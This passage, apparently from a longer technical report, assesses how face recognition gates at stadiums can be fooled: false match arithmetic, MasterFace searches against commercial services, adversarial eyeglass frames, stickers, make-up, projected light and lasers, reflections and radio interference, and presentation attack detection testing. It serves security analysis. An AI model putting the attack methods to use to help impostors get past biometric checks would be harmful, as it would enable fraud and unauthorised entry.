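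The make-up of the list therefore matters as well as its length. NIST describes a list of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm whose FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. An unlisted woman gets a false match 18% of the time and an unlisted man 0.8%. A concert whose audience consists mainly of young women from one region could have a much higher FPIR than a mixed crowd of the same size. If the true FMR for such an audience were ten times the advertised one in a million, a system with a list of 50,000 would admit 39% of similar strangers.

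Algorithms differ so much in how their false positive rates vary between demographic groups that choosing the right algorithm may matter more than adjusting the threshold. In NIST's results, one product's false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women, while another's rates stayed within a factor of three across groups. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest error rate, which protects everyone but may cause unnecessary refusals in the other groups.

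### Relatives and lookalikes

Twins and siblings are an extreme case of dependence. Grother lists them among the causes of high scores between different people in a search of 12 million police photographs. Another cause is clerical error, which can put one person in the database under two names. Apple warns that its one-in-a-million figure does not hold for twins and siblings who look alike, or for children under 13.

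According to Grother's figures, about 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin and 2.4% have a fraternal one. A whitelist of 50,000 Americans would therefore include about 350 identical twins, some of whose siblings would not be on it. This hardly changes the average FPIR, because a random stranger is very unlikely to be one of those siblings. But the siblings are much more likely than average to match, and ticket binding does little to stop them, since a twin can borrow the listed sibling's ticket and also match the face linked to it.

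The FMR accounts for unrelated lookalikes who turn up by chance, but not for those whom someone seeks out, as some criminals do. The same formula applies to such a search, with the number of candidates in place of N. At a ticket-bound gate with an FMR of one in a million, an attacker would have to examine about 690,000 random people to have an even chance of finding one who matches a given target. If the attacker considers only people of the target's sex, age and origin, and the FMR among them is one in 200, about 140 are enough.

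### Several tries

If a visitor may try Q times against one enrolled person, the chance of a false match is at most about Q × FMR, where FMR is the false match rate. Against a list of N people, the chance is 1 − (1 − FMR)^(N × Q) if each try uses an unrelated face. At an FMR of one in a million and with 50,000 people enrolled, the chance is 4.9% for one try, 22% for five and 78% for 30. At a ticket-bound gate, which compares the visitor with only one enrolled person, the chance after 30 tries is only 30 in a million.

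These figures apply to a group of friends who each try the gate once. They overstate the chances of one person who keeps trying, because a second photograph of the same face produces nearly the same template as the first. A new angle or expression may still lift a score that was just below the threshold. A walk-through lane might also give a visitor several tries without anyone noticing. If the camera takes 30 frames and the software opens the gate when any one of them matches, the visitor gets 30 closely related tries.

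NIST distinguishes the false match rate (FMR), which describes one comparison, from the false accept rate, which describes a transaction that may include several attempts. A supplier's FMR therefore doesn't account for retries.

In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat 5 to 30 tries as a typical limit in real systems, and note that the count may reset after some time or after a successful login. At a ticket-bound gate, allowing three failures per ticket limits an ordinary stranger's chance of a match to at most about three in a million. A stricter limit would inconvenience genuine visitors, who often need a second try because they blinked or looked away.

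### The dispute over MasterFaces

The calculations so far assume that the stranger has an ordinary face. A MasterFace is a synthetic face built to match as many different people as possible. Researchers measure its coverage, the share of people in a test set whom it matches. The average coverage of real faces is the FMR. Templates are spread unevenly, so a face whose template lies in a crowded region has more neighbours within the threshold and can match more people than average.

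In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), Shmelkin and colleagues used a face generator and an evolutionary search to create faces that each match many people. The search repeatedly varies a generated face and keeps the versions that match more people. In some cases, a single face matched over 20% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of photographs of 5,749 people. They then searched for more faces, each aimed at people the earlier ones had missed, and nine faces together matched 40% to 60% of the people in LFW.

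In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues repeated the search for MasterFaces with several databases and recognition systems to learn when it succeeds. They proposed that MasterFaces come from dense areas of template space. The faces generally still matched several people in simulated presentations to a camera, and the researchers called them an actual threat. In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf extended the work to six models for ordinary photographs and two for three-dimensional scans. One 3D face matched more than 32% of the people in a set of scans.

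Terhörst and colleagues disagreed in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022). They estimated how many identities fit into the template space of an ideal system, one that separates every pair of identities perfectly, and how many of these one MasterFace could match. The space holds several orders of magnitude more identities than that, so the share one MasterFace could match is insignificant. This is a sound reason to expect MasterFaces to become less effective as recognition improves. It doesn't show that they fail against any particular product, because real systems still give some people similar templates, as NIST's demographic results demonstrate.

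Paik and colleagues cite all three follow-up studies as evidence that MasterFaces worked only on outdated systems and did no better than ordinary false matches on modern ones, but only Terhörst and colleagues emphasize this. The other two groups considered the attack feasible. The findings are compatible if a MasterFace does well on the model used to build it and badly on others, and Paik and colleagues report that the follow-up studies found this sensitivity to the model. An attacker at a stadium doesn't normally have access to the stadium's model.

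Nazari and colleagues later reported higher coverage of LFW than the nine faces of 2021, which they put at 43.82%. Their method makes barely visible changes to any chosen face, producing nine versions that look identical to a human observer but match different people. Such images would be less suspicious, but the method does not solve the problem of making them work against an unknown model.

### Casting a net over template space

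Paik and colleagues found a way around this problem. They assume an attacker who knows nothing about the people enrolled and learns only whether each try succeeds. But many operators build their systems on commercial face comparison services, which anyone can buy. An attacker who identifies the service can test it with their own pictures before approaching the real system.

The researchers also changed the search. Instead of varying images and counting matches, they look for the best positions in template space. Around each position z lies a cap containing all the templates close enough to match it. For Q tries the aim is to choose z₁ to z_Q so that the caps together contain as many people as possible:

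maximise Pr[t lies in at least one cap]

where t is the template of a random enrolled person. They estimate this probability by counting how many of 93,431 people in a public dataset fall inside the caps. Overlaps are wasteful, because someone already inside one cap gains nothing from being inside another. Computer scientists call this a maximum coverage problem. Finding the exact optimum is impractical in general, but a simple greedy rule works well: take the cap that contains the most people, then the one that adds the most new people, and so on. The rule is guaranteed to reach at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best coverage available from the candidate positions.

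The service returns only similarity scores, not its templates. But scores between enough pairs of pictures determine the templates' relative positions, apart from an unknown rotation of the whole space. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the best net for the rotated templates is the original best net, rotated the same way. An existing reconstruction method then produces face images for the chosen positions. Using the service for the main experiment cost about $100.

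The gains over the same number of randomly chosen faces ranged from 2.03 to 8.17 times at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and from 1.75 to 9.50 times at 1 in 100,000, but the absolute rates are small. Each percentage below is the share of enrolled people who match at least one of the tried faces, so it is the chance of success against one person, as at a ticket-bound gate. ElasticFace is an open-source model, and the target faces came from the LFW and CASIA-WebFace datasets.

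| System and target faces | FMR | Tries | Random faces | MasterFaces | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, LFW | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% | 8.17 |
| ElasticFace, CASIA-WebFace | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.331% | 2.197% | 6.64 |
| ElasticFace, LFW | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.50 |
| Amazon, LFW | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.098% | 0.199% | 2.03 |
| Amazon, CASIA-WebFace | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.332% | 1.039% | 3.13 |
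| Amazon, CASIA-WebFace | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.008% | 0.014% | 1.75 |

The largest multiple, 9.50, thus corresponds to a success rate of about 1 in 1,300. Some multiples also rest on very few matches. The 0.014% in the last row is only one or two of CASIA-WebFace's 10,572 target faces. The researchers reported the settings that worked best, which probably inflates the results a little. As a check, they also tried MasterFaces built with their own model instead of Amazon's service. These mostly did worse against Amazon than the ones tailored to it, but with five tries at 1 in 10,000 they matched 0.189% of CASIA-WebFace, compared with 0.158% for the tailored ones. The evidence of a gain is convincing because it recurs across systems and thresholds, but the multiples are imprecise.

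Paik and colleagues calculate the chance of matching at least one of N people on a list as 1 − (1 − ρ)^N, the usual formula with the attack's success rate ρ in place of the FMR. Against Amazon's service at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, five MasterFaces matched 0.046% of the people in LFW, and five random faces matched 0.007%. With 1,000 people enrolled, this gives the attacker a 37% chance of getting in, compared with 7% for random faces. Keeping the risk to 0.1% would limit the list to two people against MasterFaces and 14 against random faces, so at that risk level this threshold is unsuitable for larger whitelists even without the attack.

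A list of 50,000 needs an FMR of 2 in 100 million, which is 500 times stricter than any FMR tested in these experiments. If the 9.50-fold gain persisted at that threshold, five tries would succeed 4.6% of the time instead of 0.5%, but nobody has measured whether the gain persists. An operator wanting a margin against such attacks could lower the FMR by another factor of ten, bind faces to tickets, or do both.

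### From an image file to a staffed gate

Paik and colleagues submitted image files directly to the software. They did not print the faces, make masks or attack any working system, and they leave physical tests to future work. At a stadium, the attacker would have to present up to 30 different faces to a camera while an attendant watched, and possibly get past presentation attack detection (PAD) each time. The reconstructed MasterFaces look like white men, although they also match women and people of other origins. The software may match one to a woman, but an attendant who sees her enrolled photograph on a screen probably won't accept it. The attack is therefore much better suited to remote login or an unattended door than to a busy turnstile.

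If some regions of template space are crowded, some real people's faces presumably fall in them, and those people will match more of a whitelist than the average stranger. They need no mask, so presentation attack detection (PAD) can't detect anything wrong. A group without tickets could not easily tell which of its members had such faces unless it could compare them on the same commercial service the venue uses. Paik and colleagues suggest that service providers add random noise to the scores they return, which would make an attacker's map of template space less accurate. Operators could also avoid naming their face-matching supplier, although clubs and vendors like to announce such contracts.

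These calculations are reliable for comparing designs. Binding a face to a ticket reduces the risk by a factor of thousands under almost any assumptions, while making the threshold twice as strict only halves it. But the calculations can't establish the risk at a particular gate without an FMR measured on that gate's cameras and visitors. NIST recommends testing the working system, including with large batches of searches run offline. For a list of 50,000, an operator could search for 3,000 people known not to be on it, using pictures from the gate cameras. If none of them matched, the operator could be 95% confident that the FPIR was below 0.1% for similar people in similar conditions. A computer could easily run the 150 million comparisons involved, but it would be hard to find 3,000 volunteers who resemble the crowd.

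## Laboratory experiments with adversarial disguises and light

A MasterFace image doesn't depict any particular person, but someone at a gate has to start from their own face and can change only part of what the camera sees, for example with glasses, make-up or light. Researchers have tested such changes on face matchers since at least 2016, though often only to evade recognition.

### Aiming for one person, or for anyone

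In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for the change δ to the face image x, within the permitted area M, that maximises

S(f(x + Mδ), b_t)

where b_t is the target's enrolled template and a limit applies to the size of δ. With full access to the network f, a computer can repeatedly make the small adjustment that raises the score fastest. Each step moves the attacker's template towards the target's.

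In a break-in attack, the attacker maximises the highest score on the list:

max S(f(x + Mδ), b_i), taken over i = 1, …, N

The toy list from the first section shows the difference. Ana's template is (2, 1, 2), Ben's is (1, −2, 2), and the threshold of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees between two templates. A new stranger's template is (1, 0, 0), which is 48 degrees from Ana's and 71 degrees from Ben's, so he matches neither. Suppose a disguise can turn his template by up to 10 degrees in any direction. He can then get within 38 degrees of Ana's template, which is close enough to open the gate. He can get no closer than 61 degrees to Ben's, so the same disguise would not get him through a 1:1 gate with Ben's ticket.

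In principle, adding people to the list can't make a break-in harder, because the attacker can ignore them, and it may make one easier, because the attacker may be able to match one of them. If a disguise could be tuned to match one random listed person in 1,000, the usual formula gives a 63% chance of matching at least one person on a list of 1,000. However, the attacker needs either the list or the scores to find that person. A longer list makes a targeted attack at a 1:N gate harder, because the software might return one of the added names instead of the target's.

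Some gates, such as Brazil's, also check a watchlist. Nazari and colleagues cover this case by giving the attacker two sets of faces. The attacker's images should together match as many people as possible in the first set and as few as possible in the second. When the second set is empty and the first is large, this becomes the MasterFace problem, and their nine images matched 57.27% to 58.5% of the people in a test set. They got this result with image files on a single network, FaceNet, to which they had full access.

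### Carrying an attack over to an unknown model

An attacker without the stadium's network can compute a change on a substitute and hope that it transfers. This sometimes works, because networks that learned the same task from similar photographs tend to respond to similar features. To improve the odds, an attacker can optimise against K substitute networks at once and maximise the average score

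(1/K) Σ S(f_k(x + Mδ), f_k(x_t)), summed over k = 1, …, K

where x_t is a photograph of the target. A change that exploits a quirk of one network raises only one term of the sum, so the average favours changes that work on all of them. Averaging over several photographs of the attacker has a similar effect on pose and lighting.

Impersonation attacks are much less likely than evasion attacks to transfer to a network the attacker has never seen, because they have to move the attacker's template towards one particular template in that network. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) computed 10,000 altered images on the VGG-Face network and tested them on AlexNet, which they had adapted to the same collection of celebrities. AlexNet misidentified most of the images but never matched one to the intended victim. Random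 guesses among the collection's 2,622 people would have picked the intended victim about four times.

This result probably understates what a determined attacker could do. The procedure stopped as soon as VGG-Face classified the image as the target, which left little margin for error on another network, and it used only one substitute network. Still, the result is a reason for caution about papers that count any error by a second network as a successful transfer. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that a patch developed on one network, ArcFace, also fooled FaceNet when people wore it. But fooling a second network is a weaker result than making it identify the wearer as a chosen person. The physical test involved ten people indoors, and the paper concedes that human observers would probably notice the patch. It leaves open whether the patch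 would work on commercial systems.

### Printed eyeglass frames and their successors

In the best-known experiment, from 2016, three researchers wore glasses with printed frames and tried to pass as other people. They had full access to two closed-set networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. Both training sets included the three researchers, so the experiment tested whether one listed person could pass as another, not whether a stranger could get in. The researchers chose their targets at random. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly.

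| People the network knew | Wearer | Target | Images labelled as the target | With a confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | B | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | C | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | A | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | C | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The average success rate without a cut-off is 68%, but none of the six pairs was close to that figure. Four worked most or all of the time, and two mostly failed. The last column is more relevant to a gate, which also requires a minimum score. With the cut-off, two of the six attacks never succeeded and two others became less reliable. Evasion was much easier, with all three wearers avoiding recognition in 80% to 100% of their images, although one needed larger frames against the smaller network.

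The researchers also tested the frames digitally by altering image files. Impersonation always succeeded against the networks trained to recognize 10 and 143 people, but in only 91.67% of attempts against one trained to recognize 2,622. They suspected that, with so many people in the larger set, other people's faces lay between some attackers and their targets.

Later work improved the frames, but impersonation remained unreliable. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) describes a successor that used a generative network to design the frames. Its wearers passed as the target in 67.58% of video frames on average. In 2023 researchers used similar accessories to attack six networks built for near-infrared cameras, succeeding in 77.77% of physical impersonation attempts and 98.33% of evasion attempts.

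*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) reports tests of stickers worn on the face. Ten volunteers each attempted to pass as three victims, for a total of 3,300 physical tests per recognition system. On average, success rates were half those in digital tests with the same stickers. The stickers still worked much better than eyeglass frames, which the paper describes as too small to fool networks trained on large collections of faces. The tests give a good idea of how lighting and pose affect the attack for these 30 pairs of attacker and victim, but 30 pairs are too few to estimate reliably how often it would work for a new pair.

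Larger stickers can work better, but they are easier to see. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack whose success rate rose from 10% to 90.32% when the stickers covered 2.5% of the image instead of 0.5%. The paper lists glasses, stickers and make-up as used for both impersonation and evasion, but lists a well-known attack with a patterned hat as evasion only. Other researchers have printed patterns on T-shirts and on face masks worn for health reasons.

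Make-up is less conspicuous. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) tested it with two cameras that imitated a live surveillance system. The system recognised participants in 47.57% of frames without make-up, 33.73% with randomly chosen make-up and 1.22% with make-up designed by an algorithm. A drop this large would help someone on a watchlist avoid recognition. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* cites other work in which high-quality make-up allowed wearers to impersonate someone else.

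### Three attackers and a list of forty

Saha and Sim compared break-in, impersonation and evasion attacks using the same method. Their attackers were a South Asian man, a white woman and an East Asian woman. A program generated versions of each attacker's face with different facial hair, marks, expressions and glasses, within limits that kept the face realistic. It used the recognition system's response to each version to choose the next. The recognition systems were an open-source library, an open network and Face++, a commercial service.

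About 21.8% of the break-in and impersonation attempts succeeded. That figure combines the two goals, so it doesn't show the difference between them, and it depends on thresholds taken from the systems' instructions. The researchers checked one of the thresholds against the scores of 35 people in each of the matching and non-matching groups, far too few to tell whether the false match rate (FMR) was one in a thousand or one in a million.

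In their test of list length, one attacker made ten attempts against each of several lists of 10 to 330 people. The longer lists were easier to break into, which supports the argument about break-ins. In sets of 20 attempts, break-ins also succeeded more often when the list included someone of the attacker's sex and ethnicity.

Evasion failed, although it was easy with printed frames. One reason is that Saha and Sim allowed only realistic changes such as a moustache or a scar, and a good matcher should recognise someone who has grown a moustache. Another is that they set a harder task than usual. In one version, the attacker's own photograph was on the list, and the attacker had to score higher against a chosen victim than against their own record. In the other, the attacker had to match nobody at all. A stranger at a whitelist gate has no record on the list, so they don't have to score higher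 against someone else than against themselves.

Two of the attackers then put makeup on their own faces to resemble successful images. One passed as the victim he had chosen, and the other passed as someone on the list. These cases show that the method can work on a real face, but they don't establish a success rate.

### Who can pass as whom

Success in these experiments depends heavily on the pair of faces. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues altered image files with full access to VGG-Face and recorded how large a change each impersonation required. They expressed this as the typical change in a pixel's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255, and found that changes above 2 were easy to see.

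With changes of at most 1.5, an attacker could impersonate 10.4% of randomly chosen targets, and young white men could impersonate 25.65% of other young white men. With changes of at most 2, young white men could impersonate about 40% of young white women and a similar share of older white men, but only 31.85% of young black men.

Individual attackers differed even more. With the limit at 2, the actress Abbie Cornish could pass as 58% of the people in the collection, the actor Aaron Yoo as 17.7% and the composer A. R. Rahman as 6.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the celebrities are white. The same celebrities formed both the list and the training data, so they could not tell which of the two caused the difference. Either way, an attacker who wants to match anybody has more possible targets if they resemble much of the crowd.

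Pose made the largest difference. With a limit of 2, an attacker could impersonate 39.9% of targets when the change had to work on one photograph of the attacker's face, 2.28% when the same change had to work on two, and 0.6% when it had to work on three. A person walking through a gate turns their head and passes through different light, so a faint pattern that works only in one pose seems nearly useless there.

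There are two reasons not to rely on this too much. First, the changes had to be almost invisible, whereas the printed frames of 2016, which worked across dozens of images, were plainly visible. Second, Li and colleagues required success on every photograph. A gate that admits a visitor as soon as one video frame matches is much easier to pass, and a moving head then gives the attacker more chances.

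### Light on the face and in the lens

Unlike a printed pattern, projected light can be adjusted during an attack. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) projected computed patterns onto people's faces. In its largest test, 25 people tried to pass as the comedian Rowan Atkinson, and 23 succeeded against FaceNet and 21 against another open network, SphereFace. These are among the highest impersonation rates for real faces, but everyone had the same target, who may have been easy to impersonate. The researchers enrolled a different photograph of the target from the one used to compute the pattern, a realistic precaution that not every study takes. The paper also gives an example of a successful attack on a commercial system. In a further test, participants tried to pass as the five people in a collection whom they most resembled, which is close to what an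 attacker trying to get in would do.

*Invisible Mask* (2018) uses infrared light, which bystanders cannot see. According to its abstract, an attacker with a photograph of the victim can impersonate that victim. Wang and colleagues, however, classify the attack as untargeted. They note that the physical test involved one attacker and four successful targets, and object that nobody checked the large simulation against physical attacks. They also point out the danger to the wearer's eyes.

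Wang and colleagues' own attack sends an infrared laser into the camera. It works best when the attacker knows both the network and the list, because they first simulate the effect to find victims they are likely to match. The paper gives the example of an 80% success rate within eight seconds. This is high for physical impersonation, but it doesn't apply to impersonating a random ticket holder, because the attacker chooses the victim. Wang and colleagues also tested systems whose networks they didn't know, including commercial models, and report that the attack was effective there too.

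Other researchers experimented with coloured light in 2024. They suspected that academics overvalue invisible changes and that people who run recognition systems worry more about attacks that are easy to carry out.

A camera that measures depth is harder to fool. *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* reports that earlier attacks had low success rates on real 3D systems, partly because they ignored unpredictable head movements and the uneven way skin reflects light. It proposes a light attack that accounts for both. Event operators rarely disclose whether their cameras measure depth.

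### A reflected face and three separate checks

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, October 2026) describes an attack based on a nineteenth-century stage illusion. The attack superimposes a reflection of the target's face on the attacker's, in the space between the attacker and the camera. Fitzsimmons and Czajka filmed 100 such combinations and tested 8,482 frames on five open recognition networks, three presentation attack detectors and four morph detectors, which look for blends of two people's faces, mainly in identity photographs.

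The experiments used recognition thresholds set at false match rates of 5% and 1%. The frames could match the attacker's own record, the target's or a third person's.

| Network | Frames matching the target, FMR 5% | Frames matching the target, FMR 1% | Frames matching a third person, FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 5.52% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 7.26% | 0% |
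| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 2.84% | 0.38% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 0% | 13.46% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka call ArcFace the most vulnerable of the five models because it accepted 32.75% of the frames at the looser threshold. Most of those frames matched a third person whom nobody had tried to impersonate, and at the stricter threshold ArcFace never returned the target. Matching the wrong person wouldn't matter to an attacker who could get in as anyone on the whitelist, but for a gate that compares the face with one ticket holder, buffalo_l was the weakest of the five.

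Both thresholds are very loose. Even at an FMR of 1%, one stranger in 100 would pass as a given ticket holder without any disguise, so 7.26% is about seven times the undisguised rate. The researchers didn't test thresholds strict enough for a gate with 50,000 people enrolled.

Success rates per video are more informative than rates per frame. With buffalo_l, 27 of the 100 videos included at least one frame that matched the target. If each of the roughly 85 frames in a video had an independent 7.26% chance of matching, nearly every video would have included a match. So the attack worked repeatedly for some pairs of people and never for the other 73, even though each video covered the full range of reflection strengths. The printed eyeglass frames of 2016 showed the same all-or-nothing pattern.

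The claim that the attack evades presentation attack detection (PAD) is weaker than it first appears. The detectors accepted about 80% to 96% of the stronger attack frames as live. But the researchers used photographs on a laptop screen instead of live people, and the detectors accepted 90% to 95% of those photographs even without the reflection. Detecting a face on a screen is a basic task of PAD, so these detectors would have missed a much simpler attack. Adding the reflection made two of the three detectors less likely to accept the image. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that live subjects wouldn't have changed their conclusions, but this is hard to accept for the PAD results in particular.

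The morph detectors, set to flag at most 3% of genuine faces, missed between 16% and 61% of attack frames. If the three kinds of check failed independently, about 1% to 4% of frames would match the target on buffalo_l and pass both other checks. This estimate is rough because the checks all examine the same picture and probably don't fail independently.

### Radio interference with the camera

In July 2026 the same two researchers had published an attack on the camera itself. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) used radio signals to disturb the pictures taken by an ordinary phone. The faces were again shown on a screen, this time those of 50 people. The matchers were six open networks and one commercial product, VeriLook.

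This is mainly an evasion attack. At an FMR of 0.1%, the interference raised VeriLook's false non-match rate (FNMR) from 0% to 22% and made a general-purpose image network from Meta fail on every comparison. It did not affect the buffalo_l and antelopev2 networks. A whitelist gate affected this way would turn approved visitors away, which could still help an intruder if staff responded by waving people through.

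Some of the altered faces matched other people, which the paper counts as a success for the attacker. With VGG-Face, this happened to 96% of the identities at a false match rate (FMR) of 5%, 30% at 1% and 14% at 0.1%. With another network, SFace, the figures were 88%, 54% and 0%. By the usual formula, an undisguised stranger would match at least one of 49 other people 92%, 39% and 5% of the time at the same settings. Most of the supposed impersonations are therefore about what chance would produce at such loose thresholds, although VGG-Face's 14% may be a real effect. The thresholds are also imprecise, because the researchers set them with 1,225 comparisons between different people, and an FMR of 0.1% allows roughly one false match among those.

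The July paper recommends networks trained with the ArcFace method as the best defence. Its two unaffected networks were both trained this way. But in October one of them, buffalo_l, accepted the reflected target more often than any other network at an FMR of 1%, so resistance to one kind of disturbance is apparently a poor guide to resistance to another.

### From the laboratory to the turnstile

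Wang and colleagues say that gates at stadiums and other public venues often use blacklists and open for anyone who isn't on them. Someone on the blacklist can get through such a gate just by not being recognized. An intruder at a whitelist gate has to be matched to someone on the list, so only the experiments that produced a match to another person are relevant, and several of those did not use a live face.

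| Experiment | Aims with some reported success | What the system received |
|---|---|---|
| Printed frames, 2016 | Chosen person; evasion | People wearing the frames |
| *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* | Chosen person; evasion | Volunteers and image files |
| *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* | Evasion | People wearing make-up |
| Saha and Sim | Chosen person; anyone listed | Mostly synthesised images, some real faces |
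| Li and colleagues | Chosen person | Image files |
| *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* | Chosen person | People under projected light |
| Wang and colleagues | Chosen person; anyone listed; evasion | People using a laser |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka, October 2026 | Chosen person; a third person by accident; evasion | Faces on a screen |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka, July 2026 | Evasion; other people by accident | Faces on a screen |

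None of these experiments took place in a moving queue. The wearers in the 2016 study stood still at a fixed distance indoors, and Wang and colleagues assume a user 20 to 60 centimetres from a camera that keeps taking pictures until it identifies somebody. That setup suits a kiosk or an office door well. In a walk-through lane, the visitor is further away and passes in a second or two, so an attack that needs eight seconds of adjustment would hold up the people behind. The interference experiment required equipment within a few centimetres of the camera, which would be difficult to arrange at a turnstile without an accomplice among the staff.

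The operators' unpublished thresholds are probably the largest unknown. The experiments mostly used closed-set networks, default settings or FMRs of 1% and above. Every comparison within a single study suggests that stricter thresholds reduce success, sometimes to zero. Attacks could still succeed at an FMR of one in a million, since some of the 2016 pairs kept a 100% success rate after the cut-off was applied. Nobody has tested most of these methods at that rate, though doing so on an open network would take few resources.

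Evidence on commercial matchers is also limited. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) reports that evaluations rarely include closed commercial camera systems. It tests attacks on both commercial services and a real camera, but only attacks meant to evade recognition. Saha and Sim included Face++, and the light-projection and laser experiments had some success against commercial products. However, a matching service that accepts an uploaded picture is only one part of a gate, and the gate's operator may add PAD, choose a stricter threshold or reject poor images before matching them.

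Attackers in the laboratory can also try as often as they like. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier sticker attacks for testing many physical variations until one worked. An attacker at the gate gets few tries and sees no scores, so would do better to rehearse on a similar system and then choose a victim for whom the disguise works. Being able to choose helps a lot because success varies so much between pairs, but a gate that ties each face to one ticket removes most of that choice.

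Attendants hardly feature in the research. Wang and colleagues assume that recognition systems usually operate without human observers. Saha and Sim used only changes they thought a guard would overlook, but no guard took part in the experiment. Unlike glowing patterns on a face, a false moustache wouldn't need explaining to an attendant. Whether an impostor would do better with such a plain disguise depends on how closely the attendant compares faces.

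## Standardised tests with photographs, screens and masks

A photograph of an enrolled person is a much simpler disguise than computed eyeglass frames or projected light. The matcher is supposed to recognise the face in the photograph, and usually does. Unless an attendant is watching, only presentation attack detection (PAD) can stop an impostor holding one up. Governments and accredited laboratories have tested PAD with thousands of photographs, screens and masks, but mostly for phone apps rather than entrances.

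### How PAD works

Some PAD software needs only a single ordinary image to detect a fake face. A print consists of tiny dots, and a screen's pixels can interfere with the camera's and produce ripples in the image. Paper and glass are also flat, so they reflect light without the highlights and soft shadows around a real nose. A neural network trained on real and fake faces learns these differences.

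Extra sensors capture information that a colour image lacks. A depth sensor shows that a photograph is flat, but it is less useful against a mask, which is shaped like a face. Under near-infrared light, which people can't see, skin looks different from many inks, screens and mask materials.

Comparing several frames reveals movement. When a real head turns, the nose shifts relative to the ears, whereas a flat picture moves as one piece. However, a video replayed on a screen can show a face blinking and smiling, so movement alone doesn't prove that a face is live.

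The system can also prompt the user for a response that an old recording won't contain. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a survey, describes apps that ask customers to perform facial actions and others that change the colour of the phone's screen. The screen's light should then show on the customer's face.

A walk-through gate can use image software, a few frames of video and built-in sensors. Infrared sensors work best at short range and under a roof, because the infrared light in sunlight can drown out their own. Prompts are practical only in a slower lane, such as one for visitors the gate has failed to clear.

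### Three error rates

The international standard for testing PAD, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines three measures that matter here:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that PAD takes for real faces.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real users' presentations that PAD takes for attacks.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks that the whole system accepts as the target.

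FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of an industry association that certifies login technology, gives the IAPAR separately for each "species" of artefact, meaning a class of artefacts that share a production method. An attack counts towards the IAPAR only if it gets past both PAD and the matcher. If *m* is the share of undetected attacks that match the target, then

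IAPAR = APCER × m

Suppose a gate has these error rates, which are invented for illustration:

| Artefact | Attacks that PAD misses (APCER) | Missed attacks that match the target (m) | Attacks that succeed (IAPAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the target | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Mask of the target | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Make-up | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |

Presentation attack detection catches 98% of the photographs, but nearly all those it misses match the target, because they show the target's face. At a ticket-bound gate with a false match rate of one in a million, holding up a photograph raises a stranger's chance of entry from 0.0001% to 1.9%, or 19,000-fold. If 50 people with touts' tickets each held up a photograph of the named ticket holder, about one would get in.

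The make-up almost always gets past PAD but rarely makes the wearer match the target, so the attack rarely succeeds. The IAPAR for make-up would understate the risk at a gate that searches a whole list, because the wearer might also match someone else on the list.

The overall miss rate can be low even when PAD often misses one type of artefact. If a supplier tested this gate with 900 photographs and 100 masks, PAD would miss 18 photographs and 30 masks, or 4.8% of all the artefacts. An attacker who knew the separate miss rates, 2% for photographs and 30% for masks, would choose a mask.

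### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested software that detects presentation attacks from a finished image or video, without special sensors or prompts. It ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. The test did not include face matching, so it reports how often the software missed attacks (APCER) and how often it flagged genuine presentations as attacks (BPCER), but not how often attacks got past a full recognition system (IAPAR).

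The table gives the share of impersonation attacks that the algorithms missed when set to flag 1% of genuine images. NIST named only the artefacts that several developers could already detect well.

| Artefact | Attack images | Missed by the best algorithm | Missed by the tenth best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| The same, cropped to hide edges and hands | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
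| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% |

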